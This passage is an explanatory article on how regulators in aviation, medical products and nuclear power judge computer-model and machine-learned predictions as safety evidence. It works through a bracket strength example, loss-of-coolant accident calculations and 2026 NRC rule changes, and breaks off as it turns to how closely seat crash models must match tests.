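# Machine-learned predictions as safety evidence in aviation, medical and nuclear regulation

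## What it means to admit a prediction as safety evidence

Regulators rely on evidence from the applicant when they decide whether an aircraft may carry passengers, a medicine or medical device may go on sale, or a nuclear reactor may start up. Much of this evidence comes from physical tests, such as loading a wing until it breaks or running a clinical trial, but applicants have long submitted calculations as well. Since the early 1940s, American aviation rules have allowed manufacturers, on one condition, to prove an airframe's strength by calculation. The regulators of reactors and medical products have since written their own rules for computer models. Applicants now also submit machine-learned evidence, meaning predictions by a model fitted to data, to support safety claims.

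### What the regulator decides

No regulator asks for proof that a product cannot fail. Before the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets a reactor operate, it must find "reasonable assurance" that operation will not endanger public health and safety. The phrase comes from *Issuance of operating license* in the Code of Federal Regulations, and the Commission kept it in the Code's chapter for newer reactor designs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) looks for the same "reasonable assurance" that a medical device is safe and effective, and weighs probable benefit against probable injury. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks an aircraft's design against a list of airworthiness requirements. Under the Code, it must also find that "no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe".

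The aviation and medical device rules both allow calculations as evidence. An applicant for an aircraft type certificate submits "test reports, and computations" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). A device manufacturer may submit any form of evidence, but the FDA relies only on "valid scientific evidence" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012). A prediction is therefore admissible in principle, and the argument is about how far to trust it.

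A safety case is the reasoning that ties such evidence to the conclusion. The British Ministry of Defence's online guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024), defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. *Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) traces the practice to accidents such as the Windscale reactor fire and the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster. These industries already had safety standards, but they were often prescriptive codes that a designer could satisfy without thinking systematically about how the system might hurt someone, or explaining that thinking to a regulator. The American rules quoted above do not use the term, but an application under them has much the same parts: a claim (this part will not break in flight), evidence for the claim, and reasoning that connects the two under stated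 assumptions.

### Why applicants calculate

The usual reason for relying on a prediction instead of a test is cost. An airframe must withstand every critical combination of loads, and the FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014), an advisory circular on the strength rule, says that proof by test alone is "impractical in most cases". Tests at the highest loads also tend to deform the specimen permanently, so engineers have to choose which load cases to test. In medicine, the reason may be that a test does harm. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance for drug makers, lists reducing animal studies among the uses of AI.

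Engineers cannot or will not reproduce some conditions, such as the rupture of a main coolant pipe in a working power reactor. In *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) repeat the old observation that engineers originally built models for applications where they could not, or would not, get experimental data. Measurements therefore tend to be scarcest in the applications where predictions matter most.

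Aviation rules address this problem by limiting when a manufacturer may rely on calculated strength. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Proof of structure*, a manufacturer may use analysis alone only if the structure conforms to those for which experience has shown the method to be reliable. Otherwise it must test. The FAA asks applicants to classify their structures by how closely they resemble tested ones. A new kind of structure normally needs new strength tests, a similar one needs fewer, and a near copy may need none. For example, if an aircraft gains weight and the designer thickens some parts and enlarges the fasteners but keeps much the same materials and layout, the old tests may be enough to support the revised calculation. If the designer changes the spacing of the ribs, the manufacturer may need more tests. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *CS 25.301 Loads* similarly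 requires manufacturers to validate their methods of calculating loads by measuring loads in flight, unless they can show that the methods are reliable.

### A bracket, from calculation to evidence

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show by calculation that an aluminium bracket on a wing flap is strong enough. The largest load expected in service, the limit load, is 10 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of a small car. The bracket must carry 1.5 times that, the ultimate load of 15 kN, without failing. A computer model divides the bracket into thousands of small elements, solves the equations of stress for each, and predicts that the bracket will break at about 18 kN. The numbers are invented, but a regulator would ask the following questions about a real calculation.

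What exactly is the model for? The context of use is the exact question that the model answers, together with the weight that its answer carries. Pathmanathan (2024), in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, a presentation for the FDA, warns against questions as broad as "Is the device safe?". For the bracket, a usable question is whether it carries 15 kN when pulled straight down at room temperature, given that the manufacturer will also break two brackets in a test rig. Without the two specimens the context of use is different, even if the model is the same, because nothing else would catch a wrong answer. (Medical regulators score this risk formally.)

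Verification checks that the computer has solved the equations correctly. Engineers first run the program on problems with known answers. They can make such a problem by choosing a solution and working out which inputs would produce it. They then confirm that the program's error shrinks at the rate theory predicts as the elements get smaller. Next, they refine the real calculation. If the error falls with the square of the element size, halving the element size cuts the error to a quarter. Suppose the coarse version gives 18.8 kN and the fine one 18.2 kN. The 0.6 kN difference is three times the remaining error, so the remaining error is about 0.2 kN and the exact solution of the equations is near 18.0 kN. This procedure, called Richardson extrapolation, doesn't involve a physical bracket, so it can't show whether the equations are the right ones.

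Validation compares the predictions with physical measurements, here taken by breaking brackets in the rig. Engineers may calibrate the model beforehand, adjusting uncertain inputs such as the friction at the bolts until it reproduces some measured strains. They cannot reuse those measurements for validation, because they have already adjusted the model to match them. The FAA expects an applicant to investigate any mismatch between test and analysis even if the specimen survives, since a bracket can hold for reasons that the model misses. Many machine-learning practitioners use "validation" to mean tuning a model during development, but the FDA avoids this usage. Jakeman and colleagues likewise distinguish validation from cross-validation, which estimates a model's accuracy only on data like those that trained it.

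Uncertainty quantification estimates how far a prediction may be from the truth and how likely an error of that size is. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is inherent randomness, such as the variation in strength between batches of aluminium. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, as when nobody has measured the friction at the bolts or the model omits one of the ways the metal tears. More measurement can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but it can only describe aleatory uncertainty more exactly.

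The difference can decide whether a part is safe. Suppose that breaking loads follow a bell curve with an average of 18 kN and a standard deviation of 0.5 kN. The required 15 kN is six standard deviations below the average, and about one bracket in a billion would fail at that load. Now suppose that too little is known about the bolts to rule out a true average as low as 16 kN. With that average, the required load would be only two standard deviations below it, and about one bracket in 44 would fail. Even a perfect measurement of the scatter in the metal would not reveal this.

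Physical tests have uncertainties too. The one bracket tested may be unusually strong. The FAA therefore requires a higher test load when a manufacturer relies on tests alone for a part that is the only path for a flight load. For metals it accepts a factor of 1.15, so the bracket would have to hold 17.25 kN.

Finally, the manufacturer may use the model only within its application domain, the permitted range of conditions. This might be brackets of one alloy, 3 to 6 millimetres thick, at stated temperatures. Using the model outside the conditions that the data cover is extrapolation. Jakeman and colleagues distinguish four domains in the life of a model and illustrate them with a model of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland.

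| Domain | For the bracket | For the glacier |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Textbook shapes with exact answers | Simple solutions for the whole ice sheet |
| Calibration | Strains measured at low loads | Surface speed of the ice in a steady state |
| Validation | Breaking loads of a few specimens | Movement over the last decade of the line where the ice begins to float |
| Application | Every bracket in service, for the life of the aircraft | Change in the glacier's mass by 2100 |

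From the top of the table to the bottom, the physical processes become more complicated and the data scarcer, and the regulator's decision concerns the bottom row. A good validation result is therefore not enough for acceptance. The modeller still has to estimate how much uncertainty the step from validation to application adds. The FDA uses the term "credibility" for the trust based on all this evidence, and grants it only for a particular context of use.

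### Laws and data

The bracket model is a physics-based simulation. Its equations come from how metal stretches under stress and from the balance of forces, which also holds for brackets that nobody has built yet. Jakeman and colleagues describe this approach as deductive and machine learning as inductive. A developer could instead give a neural network the dimensions and breaking loads of 500 tested brackets. Training would adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs came close to the measured loads. The network might then predict the breaking load of a 501st bracket accurately and in milliseconds. But it contains no balance of forces unless the developer builds one in, and if all 500 brackets had round holes, there is little reason to believe its prediction for a bracket with a square hole.

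Learned models are also harder to verify. For most neural networks, nobody knows how fast the error should fall, so an engineer cannot repeat the step from 18.8 and 18.2 to 18.0. More data or a larger network may not reduce the error, and training runs from different random starting points produce different models. Jakeman and colleagues advise developers to train repeatedly, with different samples and starting points, and to report the spread. They offer less advice on errors in the model's structure. Researchers have made some progress in estimating these errors for hybrids that keep reliable physical equations, but they still lack dependable methods for purely learned models.

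In practice the two kinds of model overlap. The bracket simulation needs the alloy's strength and a criterion for when the alloy tears, and engineers get both by fitting curves to data from test specimens. Pathmanathan lists two sorts of hybrid, a first-principles model with a data-driven part inside it and a machine-learning model trained on the results of a first-principles model. The second sort, called a surrogate model, runs faster than the simulation but inherits its errors and adds some of its own. Some networks learn without any measured or simulated data, because training penalises them for violating the governing equations.

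The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) nevertheless applies only to physics-based, mechanistic and other first-principles models. Pathmanathan explains that it covers the first-principles components of hybrid models but excludes purely statistical or data-driven models. Yet the FDA later took the main concepts in its draft advice on AI for drug makers from an engineering standard written for physics-based models of medical devices. Whether a model is called physics-based or data-driven is therefore a poor guide to how much checking it needs. It is more useful to ask which parts were fitted, to what data, and how strongly the answer depends on them.

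Jakeman and colleagues turn questions of this kind into 16 recommendations in four areas. Four concern problem definition, in which the developer states the model's purpose, domains, outputs and structure. Two concern verification and three concern validation, including a recommendation that developers carry every source of uncertainty through to the final prediction. The remaining seven, on continuous credibility building, mostly concern recording where the data came from and how the developer cleaned them and chose the settings, and comparing the model's performance with that of older methods. The recommendations are addressed to researchers and do not bind applicants, but the publishing habits behind them also matter to regulators, because published accuracy figures are a flattering selection of results. In a survey that Jakeman and colleagues cite, 79% of 76 machine-learning papers on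 fluid flow claimed to beat standard methods after comparison with a weak baseline, and 94.8% of 232 abstracts reported only positive results.

### Three roles for AI in the evidence

AI can predict a physical result, such as the load at which a bracket breaks. The FDA gives a hypothetical medical example in which a model predicts which participants in a drug trial are at low risk of a life-threatening reaction, and those people go home after dosing instead of spending 24 hours under observation. AI can also judge the result of a real test. In the FDA's other example, a system examines images of actual medicine vials and decides whether each contains the right volume.

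The third role is to write the safety argument. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (Andreasyan, Struve and colleagues, 2026) proposes using language models to draft failure analyses and other safety documents for car electronics. Because language models sometimes invent facts, the proposal would tie each draft to a database that links every requirement to its evidence. The FDA's guidance does not cover the use of AI to draft submissions, provided that this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

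Mistakes in these roles are found in different ways. A measurement can show that a prediction is wrong. A wrong judgement makes the measurement itself unreliable, so finding the mistake takes a second, independent judge. A well-written argument can contain a false statement about sound tests, which a reviewer will notice only by checking the test records.

AI installed in a product, such as software that helps fly an aircraft, keeps running after approval and can cause an accident directly, while a model that only supplies evidence can cause harm through the regulator's decision. Pathmanathan similarly distinguishes simulations that a manufacturer uses to answer a question about a device's safety from software inside the device that simulates the patient. Aviation authorities have developed requirements for installed AI, called learning assurance, and applicants sometimes borrow from them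 for models that only produce evidence.

### Evidence for the evidence

An applicant who submits a learned prediction makes one claim about the product and another about the model, and both need evidence. To some extent this is true of any evidence, since even a test rig needs a calibrated load gauge. But a simulation of the bracket is supported by all the other structures for which the same mechanics has worked, while a learned model depends almost entirely on its own data and the tests people have run on it. The evidence for the model therefore depends on physical measurements, which the applicant wanted to avoid. Using the model is worthwhile only if a modest number of measurements can support a much larger number of predictions.

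A high score on past data does not show whether they can. Cunha and colleagues argue that predictive accuracy alone is insufficient for engineering use, and that the amount of validation should grow with the consequences of relying on the model. They also note that AI systems often return a single number with no indication of confidence. Statistical methods such as conformal prediction can add one, by using a model's past errors to put an interval around each new prediction that contains the true value with a chosen frequency. The standard form of this guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, which is in doubt for a bracket with a square hole.

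Applicants struggled with the second claim before they brought learned models. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (Lenz, 2022) reports that when the FDA drafted its guidance on first-principles simulations of medical devices in 2021, it complained that submissions "often lack a clear rationale" for why their models should be considered credible.

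## Computer calculations of loss-of-coolant accidents in reactors

Evidence that a reactor's emergency cooling could cope with a broken coolant pipe has to come mostly from calculation. In 1974, American regulators issued a rule for these calculations that prescribed pessimistic assumptions. Since 1988 they have also accepted realistic models if the applicant states the uncertainty.

### The accident

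A loss-of-coolant accident begins when water escapes from a reactor's cooling circuit faster than the normal supply can replace it. Most American power reactors keep this water at about 155 times atmospheric pressure so that it stays liquid at around 300°C. If the largest pipe breaks, the pressure collapses, and most of the water turns to steam or rushes out within about half a minute. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay in the fuel still produces about 6% of full power in the first seconds. In a reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is about 180 megawatts, and little water is left to carry it away.

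The fuel sits in thousands of thin zirconium-alloy tubes, called cladding. Hot zirconium reacts with steam. The reaction releases hydrogen and heat, speeds up as the metal gets hotter, and leaves the tubes brittle. The tubes may then shatter when emergency water reaches them, and the fuel may fall into a heap that water cannot cool. The emergency core cooling system must cover the core with water before this happens. Tanks under gas pressure empty into the circuit once its pressure has dropped, and pumps then take over. The amount of this water that reaches the core depends partly on the steam flowing against it.

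A full-scale test of a loss-of-coolant accident would wreck a plant worth billions of dollars, might release radioactive material, and would cover only one case. The U.S. rule, 10 CFR 50.46 (eCFR, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*), requires calculations instead. It covers pipe breaks of every size up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe, with water pouring from both ends. An applicant must analyze breaks of enough sizes and at enough locations to be sure of including the worst.

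### Prescribed pessimism

Around 1970, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on Semiscale, a small mock-up of a reactor with an electrically heated core. In some tests, steam held back the emergency water, and about 90% of the water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The computer programs of the time, which nuclear engineers call codes, had not predicted this. Semiscale did not closely resemble a commercial reactor, so the tests did not prove that emergency cooling would fail in a real one.

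The Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, issued interim criteria in 1971 and opened public hearings on them in January 1972. The Union of Concerned Scientists cross-examined witnesses on behalf of a coalition of citizens' groups, and several engineers from the government's own laboratories said that they doubted the codes. The manufacturers answered that their calculations erred on the safe side. The hearings lasted more than a hundred days and produced over 20,000 pages of transcript. The final rule of January 1974 lowered the permitted cladding temperature from 2,300°F to 2,200°F. It has five criteria:

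| Criterion | Limit |
|---|---|
| Peak cladding temperature | 2,200°F (1,204°C) |
| Oxidation of the cladding | 17% of its thickness at any point |
| Hydrogen | 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted |
| Shape of the core | Water can still cool it |
| Long-term cooling | Temperature stays acceptably low for as long as the decay heat requires |

All five limits apply to results calculated by a model, so whether a plant complies depends as much on the choice of model as on the limits.

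The Commission told applicants what to assume where knowledge was poor, before anyone had established how accurate the codes were. It chose assumptions that would make the predicted accident worse and listed them in Appendix K to the same part of the Code. The applicant had to assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power when the pipe broke, and that decay heat was 20% above the standard curve of the time. The applicant also had to count as lost any emergency water injected while steam was still holding it back. If a stretch of cladding dried out in the first phase of the accident, the applicant could not assume that efficient boiling would resume there during that phase, even if the code predicted it. For the reaction between zirconium and steam, Appendix K prescribes the Baker-Just equation of 1962, which gives high reaction rates at the relevant temperatures.

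An assumption of this kind is easy to enforce, because a reviewer can see whether the applicant multiplied the decay heat by 1.2. But nobody can tell how far the combined result lies from the truth, and some people doubt that it is always on the safe side. A notice from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation in 1975, describes a petition that argued from experiments that parts of the criteria and models "are not conservative". The petitioner wanted reaction rates taken from those experiments instead.

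Pessimistic assumptions about one accident can also draw attention away from another. Much of the effort in the 1970s went into analyzing the largest break, but the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 began with a small leak through a valve that had stuck open. The NRC then added requirements for testing models of small breaks.

### Realistic models with stated uncertainty

Meanwhile, the government had built a reactor to stage the accident, the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT) in Idaho. Its nuclear core produced 50 megawatts, about a sixtieth of the power of a large commercial plant. In a large-break test in May 1979, the cladding temperature peaked at about 1,190°F (640°C). A surge of water had cooled the rods within seconds, an effect that Appendix K did not let applicants rely on. In 1982 the engineers repeated the test at similar power but let the main pumps run down almost at once.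 The early surge did not occur, and the cladding reached about 1,480°F (805°C).

Both peaks were far below 2,200°F, which supported the view that the prescribed calculations were very pessimistic. But the peaks differed by nearly 300°F because of how the pumps behaved, so a realistic model would have to get such details right. Researchers also debated whether the thermocouples attached to the outside of the rods had helped cool the rods.

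Under the amendment of September 1988, applicants may still follow Appendix K, or they may use a realistic model of the accident if they compare it with experiments and estimate the uncertainty in both the method and its inputs. Applicants who use a realistic model must show "a high level of probability" that the results would stay within the limits. The rule gives no figure, but NRC guidance from 1989 accepted 95%. Utilities had a commercial reason to want the change, since a lower calculated peak temperature can support a higher power output.

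### Building the case for a model

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.203 (2005) describes how to develop a model for this purpose. It uses the term "evaluation model" for the computer programs together with the assumptions, input values and procedures for applying them to a particular accident. The guide divides the work into four stages, followed by a decision. A companion document for NRC staff, *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), lists what reviewers should check.

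**Requirements.** The applicant first states which accident and type of plant the model is for, and which outputs matter, such as peak cladding temperature. This amounts to defining the context of use. Experts then list the physical processes in each phase of the accident and rank them by their effect on those outputs. The flow of water out of the break would rank high, for instance, so the model would need to predict it accurately. Low-ranked processes may be modelled more crudely. The ranking saves much work, but it relies on the experts' judgement, and they cannot rank a process they have not thought of.

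Next, the applicant collects a set of experiments, called the assessment base, to test the model against. Separate-effects tests isolate one process, such as rising water cooling a hot rod. Integral tests, such as those in LOFT, show how the processes act together in a whole circuit. The applicant needs both, because a model can predict each process correctly and still be wrong about how they interact.

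Most of these facilities are smaller than a reactor, so the applicant must also work out what changes with size. If engineers build a mock-up at full height but with a fiftieth of the cross-section and power, each litre of water receives the right amount of heat from the core. But the pipes are about seven times narrower (the square root of 50), so each litre touches about seven times as much hot metal wall. The walls therefore boil off a larger share of the water than in a real plant. The NRC calls such effects scaling distortions, and the applicant must identify them and estimate their effect on the comparison.

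The Semiscale result was partly due to the small size of the apparatus. In the 1980s German engineers built the Upper Plenum Test Facility, which had a full-size reactor vessel and simulated the core by injecting steam and water. In the wide gap around the core, steam rose on the side near the broken pipe while emergency water fell on the other side. More water got through than expected from the small experiments. The small tests had been pessimistic, but engineers could not have safely assumed that.

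**Model development.** The applicant then builds the model or adapts an existing one. Its core is a set of balances for mass, momentum and energy, which hold under very broad conditions. They contain more unknowns than equations, however, so the model also needs closure relationships, such as formulas for the heat that passes from a rod to the steam around it. Engineers usually fit these to experiments, and their range is much narrower. As the NRC's review document points out, a simple law of cooling may fail where radiation carries much of the heat, although the energy balance still holds there. Like the bracket simulation, a reactor code therefore depends on fitted data. (One family of these formulas predicts when boiling will stop cooling the fuel properly.)

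To show that the model is adequate, the applicant tests each closure relationship separately and then tests the whole model against the integral experiments. Reviewers require the tests to use the exact version of the code submitted for approval, because even a small change can alter results that seemed unrelated to it. The tests must also use the same settings as the plant calculation. The applicant has to compare the predictions with all the important measurements from each experiment, because a code that predicts too much heat and too much cooling might still produce the right cladding temperature. Those two errors might not cancel in a real plant.

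The last stage is deciding whether the model is adequate. The combined uncertainty must be smaller than the margin between the prediction and the safety limit. If it isn't, the applicant returns to an earlier stage, perhaps to improve a formula or run another experiment.

After approval, 10 CFR 50.46 requires the plant's owner to report at least once a year every change or error that affects the calculated temperature, and to report within 30 days if the effect exceeds 50°F. The owner must add up the sizes of smaller effects regardless of sign, so one error of 30°F upwards and another of 30°F downwards count as 60°F, even though they cancel out in the final temperature. Errors of this size can matter because some plants have little margin. The calculated peak for the Palo Verde plant in Arizona was 2,110°F in 2007, only 90°F below the limit.

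### Why 59 runs suffice

To estimate the uncertainty of a realistic calculation, an analyst assigns a probability distribution to each uncertain input, such as the decay heat, the flow through the break or the numbers in the closure relationships. The computer draws a random value for each input and calculates the accident. The analyst repeats this with new draws, but each run takes a lot of computing time, so the analyst must decide how many runs are enough.

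Let *T* be the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. The analyst doesn't know *T* and wants a number that is probably at least as high. A single random run has a 0.95 chance of falling below *T*. The chance that 59 independent runs all do so is 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times:

0.95^59 ≈ 0.049

The chance that at least one run reaches *T* or goes above it is therefore

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.951

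If the analyst reports the hottest of the 59 runs, the reported temperature will be at least *T* in just over 95% of such exercises. With 58 runs, the figure would be 94.9%. Engineers call this a 95/95 result. The first 95 is the percentage of possible runs that the bound should cover, and the second is the confidence that it does. The American statistician Samuel Wilks published the underlying theory in 1941.

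The number of runs required does not depend on the number of uncertain inputs or the outputs' probability distribution, which makes the method convenient for large codes. Analysts need more runs to bound temperature, oxidation and hydrogen jointly, and a common extension of the formula gives 124.

The draws must be random, and the analyst must accept the first set. Someone who ran three sets of 59 and submitted the one with the lowest peak would have about a 14% chance of reporting a temperature below *T*, instead of 5%. If the input ranges are too narrow, the 59 runs will also bound too narrow a spread of temperatures.

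Even when the analyst does all this properly, the result describes only the code's outputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the outputs follow a bell curve with an average of 1,800°F and a standard deviation of 120°F. *T* is then about 1,997°F, and the hottest of 59 runs will typically be near 2,080°F. Suppose also that the code leaves out some process and so predicts temperatures 250°F too low in every run. Real temperatures would then average 2,050°F, and about 11% of cases would exceed the limit of 2,200°F. The 59 runs would not reveal this error because all of them contain it.

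A learned surrogate of the code would not reduce the 250°F. A developer could train a neural network on several hundred runs and then evaluate it a million times in a few minutes. Even if the network imitated the code perfectly, this would only reduce the sampling error in *T*, to about half a degree.

| | Temperature | Margin below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest of 59 runs of the code (typical) | 2,080°F | 120°F |
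| 95% point from a million surrogate runs | 1,997°F | 203°F |
| True 95% point | 2,247°F | None: 47°F over |

The surrogate estimates *T* more precisely, but its answer is further from the truth. With a sample of only 59 runs, the hottest run usually lands well above *T*, which leaves some extra margin by accident. The surrogate removes that margin. The developer could find many of the surrogate's own errors by comparing it with code runs not used in training, but this would not reveal the code's mistake.

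Only measurements of the physical process can do that. If the code gave temperatures 250°F too low in the LOFT tests, the applicant could correct the formula or add 250°F to the result. The method of Regulatory Guide 1.203 requires estimating such biases for this reason. But if the process missing from the code became important only at full size, the code's results might still agree with the LOFT measurements.

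Even an exact prediction would not help much if the limit itself were wrong. The NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new criteria after research found further ways that cladding becomes brittle. McCree's *Draft Final Rule* (2016) asked the commissioners to approve a final version, but in July 2026 the Code still listed no amendment to 50.46 after 2007. A 2022 petition asked the NRC to abolish the temperature and oxidation limits.

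### Designs without a record

The 50.46 criteria and the experiments behind them concern reactors cooled by ordinary water. Some newer designs use other coolants or rely on natural circulation instead of pumps. A further rule for these, 10 CFR 50.43(e), is part of eCFR's *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications*. It covers designs that differ significantly from water-cooled reactors licensed before 1997, and those that perform their safety functions by passive or other innovative means.

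The applicant can test a prototype plant over a sufficient range of normal conditions, disturbances and specified accidents. The NRC may then require extra safety features or a particular kind of site to protect the public during the tests. Without a prototype, the applicant must meet three conditions. It must demonstrate the performance of each safety feature and show that the features' effects on one another are acceptable, using analysis, test programmes, experience or a combination of them for both. There must also be enough data to assess the analytical tools over the same range of conditions.

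An applicant can therefore demonstrate a safety feature by analysis alone, but only if someone has been able to check the analysis against data. The aviation rule on proof of structure sets a similar condition. The nuclear requirement would also apply to a learned model. A network trained only on a code's output would not supply the data needed for that check, however many predictions it made.

### The NRC's changes of 2026

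On 22 October 2026, the NRC announced a final rule on where these data may come from. The Department of Energy and the Department of War (formerly Defense) can authorise demonstration reactors without an NRC licence. Under a new paragraph, 50.43(f), a company that later applies for a commercial licence may refer to such an authorisation to show that its design performs its safety functions. The company must explain how the earlier work satisfies the NRC's requirements, including 50.43(e), and address any differences in the design, site, hazards or safety assumptions.

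The rule carries out an executive order of May 2025, under which the NRC should concentrate on new risks and not revisit those that the other departments have already addressed. When the NRC proposed the rule in April 2026, it expected to avoid duplicate technical reviews. The April draft also listed a prior authorisation with successful testing as a third option, alongside the two in 50.43(e). The final version instead ties the authorisation to the requirements of 50.43(e), and so appears to keep the demand for data. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), the agency received 136 comment submissions and clarified in response that applicants remain responsible for meeting every applicable requirement. In November it added guidance on planning for the overlap between the departments' requirements and its own. Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor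 designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026) notes that using the guidance is voluntary.

Measurements from a working demonstration reactor could be very good evidence, since they come from the real machine, but their value for accident analysis depends on how the reactor was operated. A reactor that has run only at steady power provides little data on what happens when a pipe breaks. An authorisation, by contrast, records another agency's judgement, which may itself rest on calculations. If the NRC accepts it without repeating the review, there is one less chance to find an error in those calculations. Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026) reports a related criticism of the wider programme, that President Trump's orders of May 2025, which set an 18-month deadline for approving new designs, reduced the NRC's independence.

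The NRC published a much larger proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, on 1 July 2026. It combines 17 measures, by Power Magazine's count, and the agency estimates that they would save it and the industry $1.86 billion. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says in Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) that the proposal removes "unnecessary conservatism". Three of the measures could affect accident calculations.

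The most direct proposed change is a new section, 50.221, on the credibility of modelling and simulation. A plant's owner now needs the NRC's approval for certain changes to its calculation methods. Under the proposal, it could make many of these changes without that approval if it had an acceptable programme of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) reviewed the idea in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). For models of low or medium risk, the review describes a shift from approving each model to approving the owner's process for deciding whether a model is credible. The committee wants the guidance to define "modeling and simulation" explicitly to include everything from traditional accident codes to digital twins, which are computer replicas of a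 particular plant.

Replacing an approved code with a learned surrogate would presumably count as a change of method. Under the programme, the owner would rank the risk of a wrong answer using a procedure that the NRC had approved in advance, and the need for a review would depend on that ranking. A peak cladding temperature close to the limit should rank high, but the owner would make that decision.

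Another measure, section 50.220, would let applicants propose their own acceptance criteria in place of prescribed ones, as long as they kept adequate layers of protection and sufficient safety margins. The 2,200°F limit looks like one they could replace. The third measure would sort accidents by the likely frequency of the event that starts them. Applicants would keep using the traditional conservative methods for events expected at least once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. For rarer events, down to once in a million years, they could use realistic assumptions and evaluate the key uncertainties. They could leave out even rarer events unless another regulation required them. The largest pipes are estimated to rupture far less often than once in 10,000 years, but section 50.46 explicitly requires applicants to calculate that accident, so the calculation would remain compulsory unless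 the NRC changed that rule as well.

The ACRS generally supports the proposal. It agrees that prescriptive rules have sometimes been excessively conservative, but warns that removing them could accidentally introduce new weaknesses. It also thinks that developers of advanced reactors may find the modelling programme hard to use. Unlike established manufacturers, they have little operating experience or test data with which to show that their models are credible.

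## Simulated crash tests of aircraft seats

Engineers can compare a computer model of an aircraft seat crash directly with the kind of test it would replace, because laboratories can crash real seats. Nobody can stage a full-scale coolant accident in a working power reactor to check a model in the same way. The FAA has had a procedure for accepting seat crash models since 2003. It applies mainly to modified versions of seats that have already passed the physical test.

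### The physical test

The seat rule for large passenger aircraft, 14 CFR 25.562, describes two simulated crashes. Technicians bolt the seat to a sled on a track, strap in a 170-pound (77 kg) dummy fitted with sensors, and change the sled's speed abruptly.

In the vertical test, most of the force comes from below, as when an aircraft drops onto the ground. Technicians tilt the seat 30 degrees nose-down. The vertical speed must change by at least 35 feet per second (24 mph), and the deceleration must peak at 14 g or more (14 times the acceleration of gravity) within 0.08 seconds. In the forward test, technicians turn the seat 10 degrees to one side and twist the floor rails out of line, because a real cabin floor may buckle. The speed must change by at least 44 feet per second (30 mph), and the deceleration must peak at 16 g or more within 0.09 seconds.

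| Measurement on the dummy | Limit |
|---|---|
| Head Injury Criterion (HIC) | 1,000 units |
| Compression of the lower spine | 1,500 lb (6.7 kN) |
| Compression of each thigh bone | 2,250 lb (10 kN) |
| Tension in the shoulder straps | 1,750 lb for one strap, 2,000 lb for a pair |

The lap belt must also stay on the pelvis. The seat may bend, but not so far that it slows an evacuation, and it must stay attached to the floor. Thigh loads rarely approach the limit, so the FAA lets manufacturers rely on data from earlier tests instead of measuring the loads every time.

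The head injury score combines how hard the head decelerates with how long this lasts:

HIC = the largest value of (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × (average acceleration between *t*₁ and *t*₂)^2.5

Times are in seconds and accelerations in g. If the head averages 65.3 g for 20 milliseconds, the score is 0.020 × 65.3^2.5, or about 690. Because of the exponent, a 10% increase in acceleration raises the score by 27%.

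All these limits apply to a dummy. The FAA also defines the "occupant" of a seat model as the dummy, so the model only has to predict what the sled test would have shown. Neither the test nor the model can show how well the dummy represents an injured passenger.

### Which seats a model can cover

The seat rule allows "rational analysis based on dynamic tests of a similar type seat" as an alternative to testing. When the FAA proposed a comparable rule for small aircraft in 1986, it thought there was too little data for calculation to replace tests, but it worded the rule to allow this in the future. A consortium of companies, universities and government agencies then developed a method. Manufacturers also lobbied Congress. According to the FAA's *Use of Dynamic Analysis Methods for Seat Certification* (2012), Congress ordered the agency to form a working group with industry on streamlining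 seat approvals.

*Los Angeles ACO Experience* (Farina, 2012) describes two seat makers that had tried modelling with an FAA office in the previous two years. Both mostly sold variants of existing seats and could deliver a new configuration in as little as three months. They hoped modelling would save time and mean fewer costly development tests.

The FAA's *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2018), Advisory Circular 20-146A, sets out the current conditions for using computer models to certify seats. The circular isn't binding, and an applicant may propose another method. Under the circular, a manufacturer can use a model to find the worst case among many seat positions, cushions and belt attachments, and then test that case physically. It can also submit a model's results instead of a test, but only for a change to a baseline seat, meaning one that has already passed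 the dynamic tests. The new seat must belong to the same family, with equivalent parts carrying the load from the passenger to the floor, but details such as leg spacing or rivet position may differ.

Some changes still require sled tests, mainly significant changes to the material of the seat's floor attachments or to how they transfer load. The FAA is also cautious about joints elsewhere in the seat, because they contain small gaps and the load can take several paths through them. If a new cabin layout would make an occupant's head strike something at a much higher speed, the manufacturer will probably have to test that too.

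### How closely the model must match

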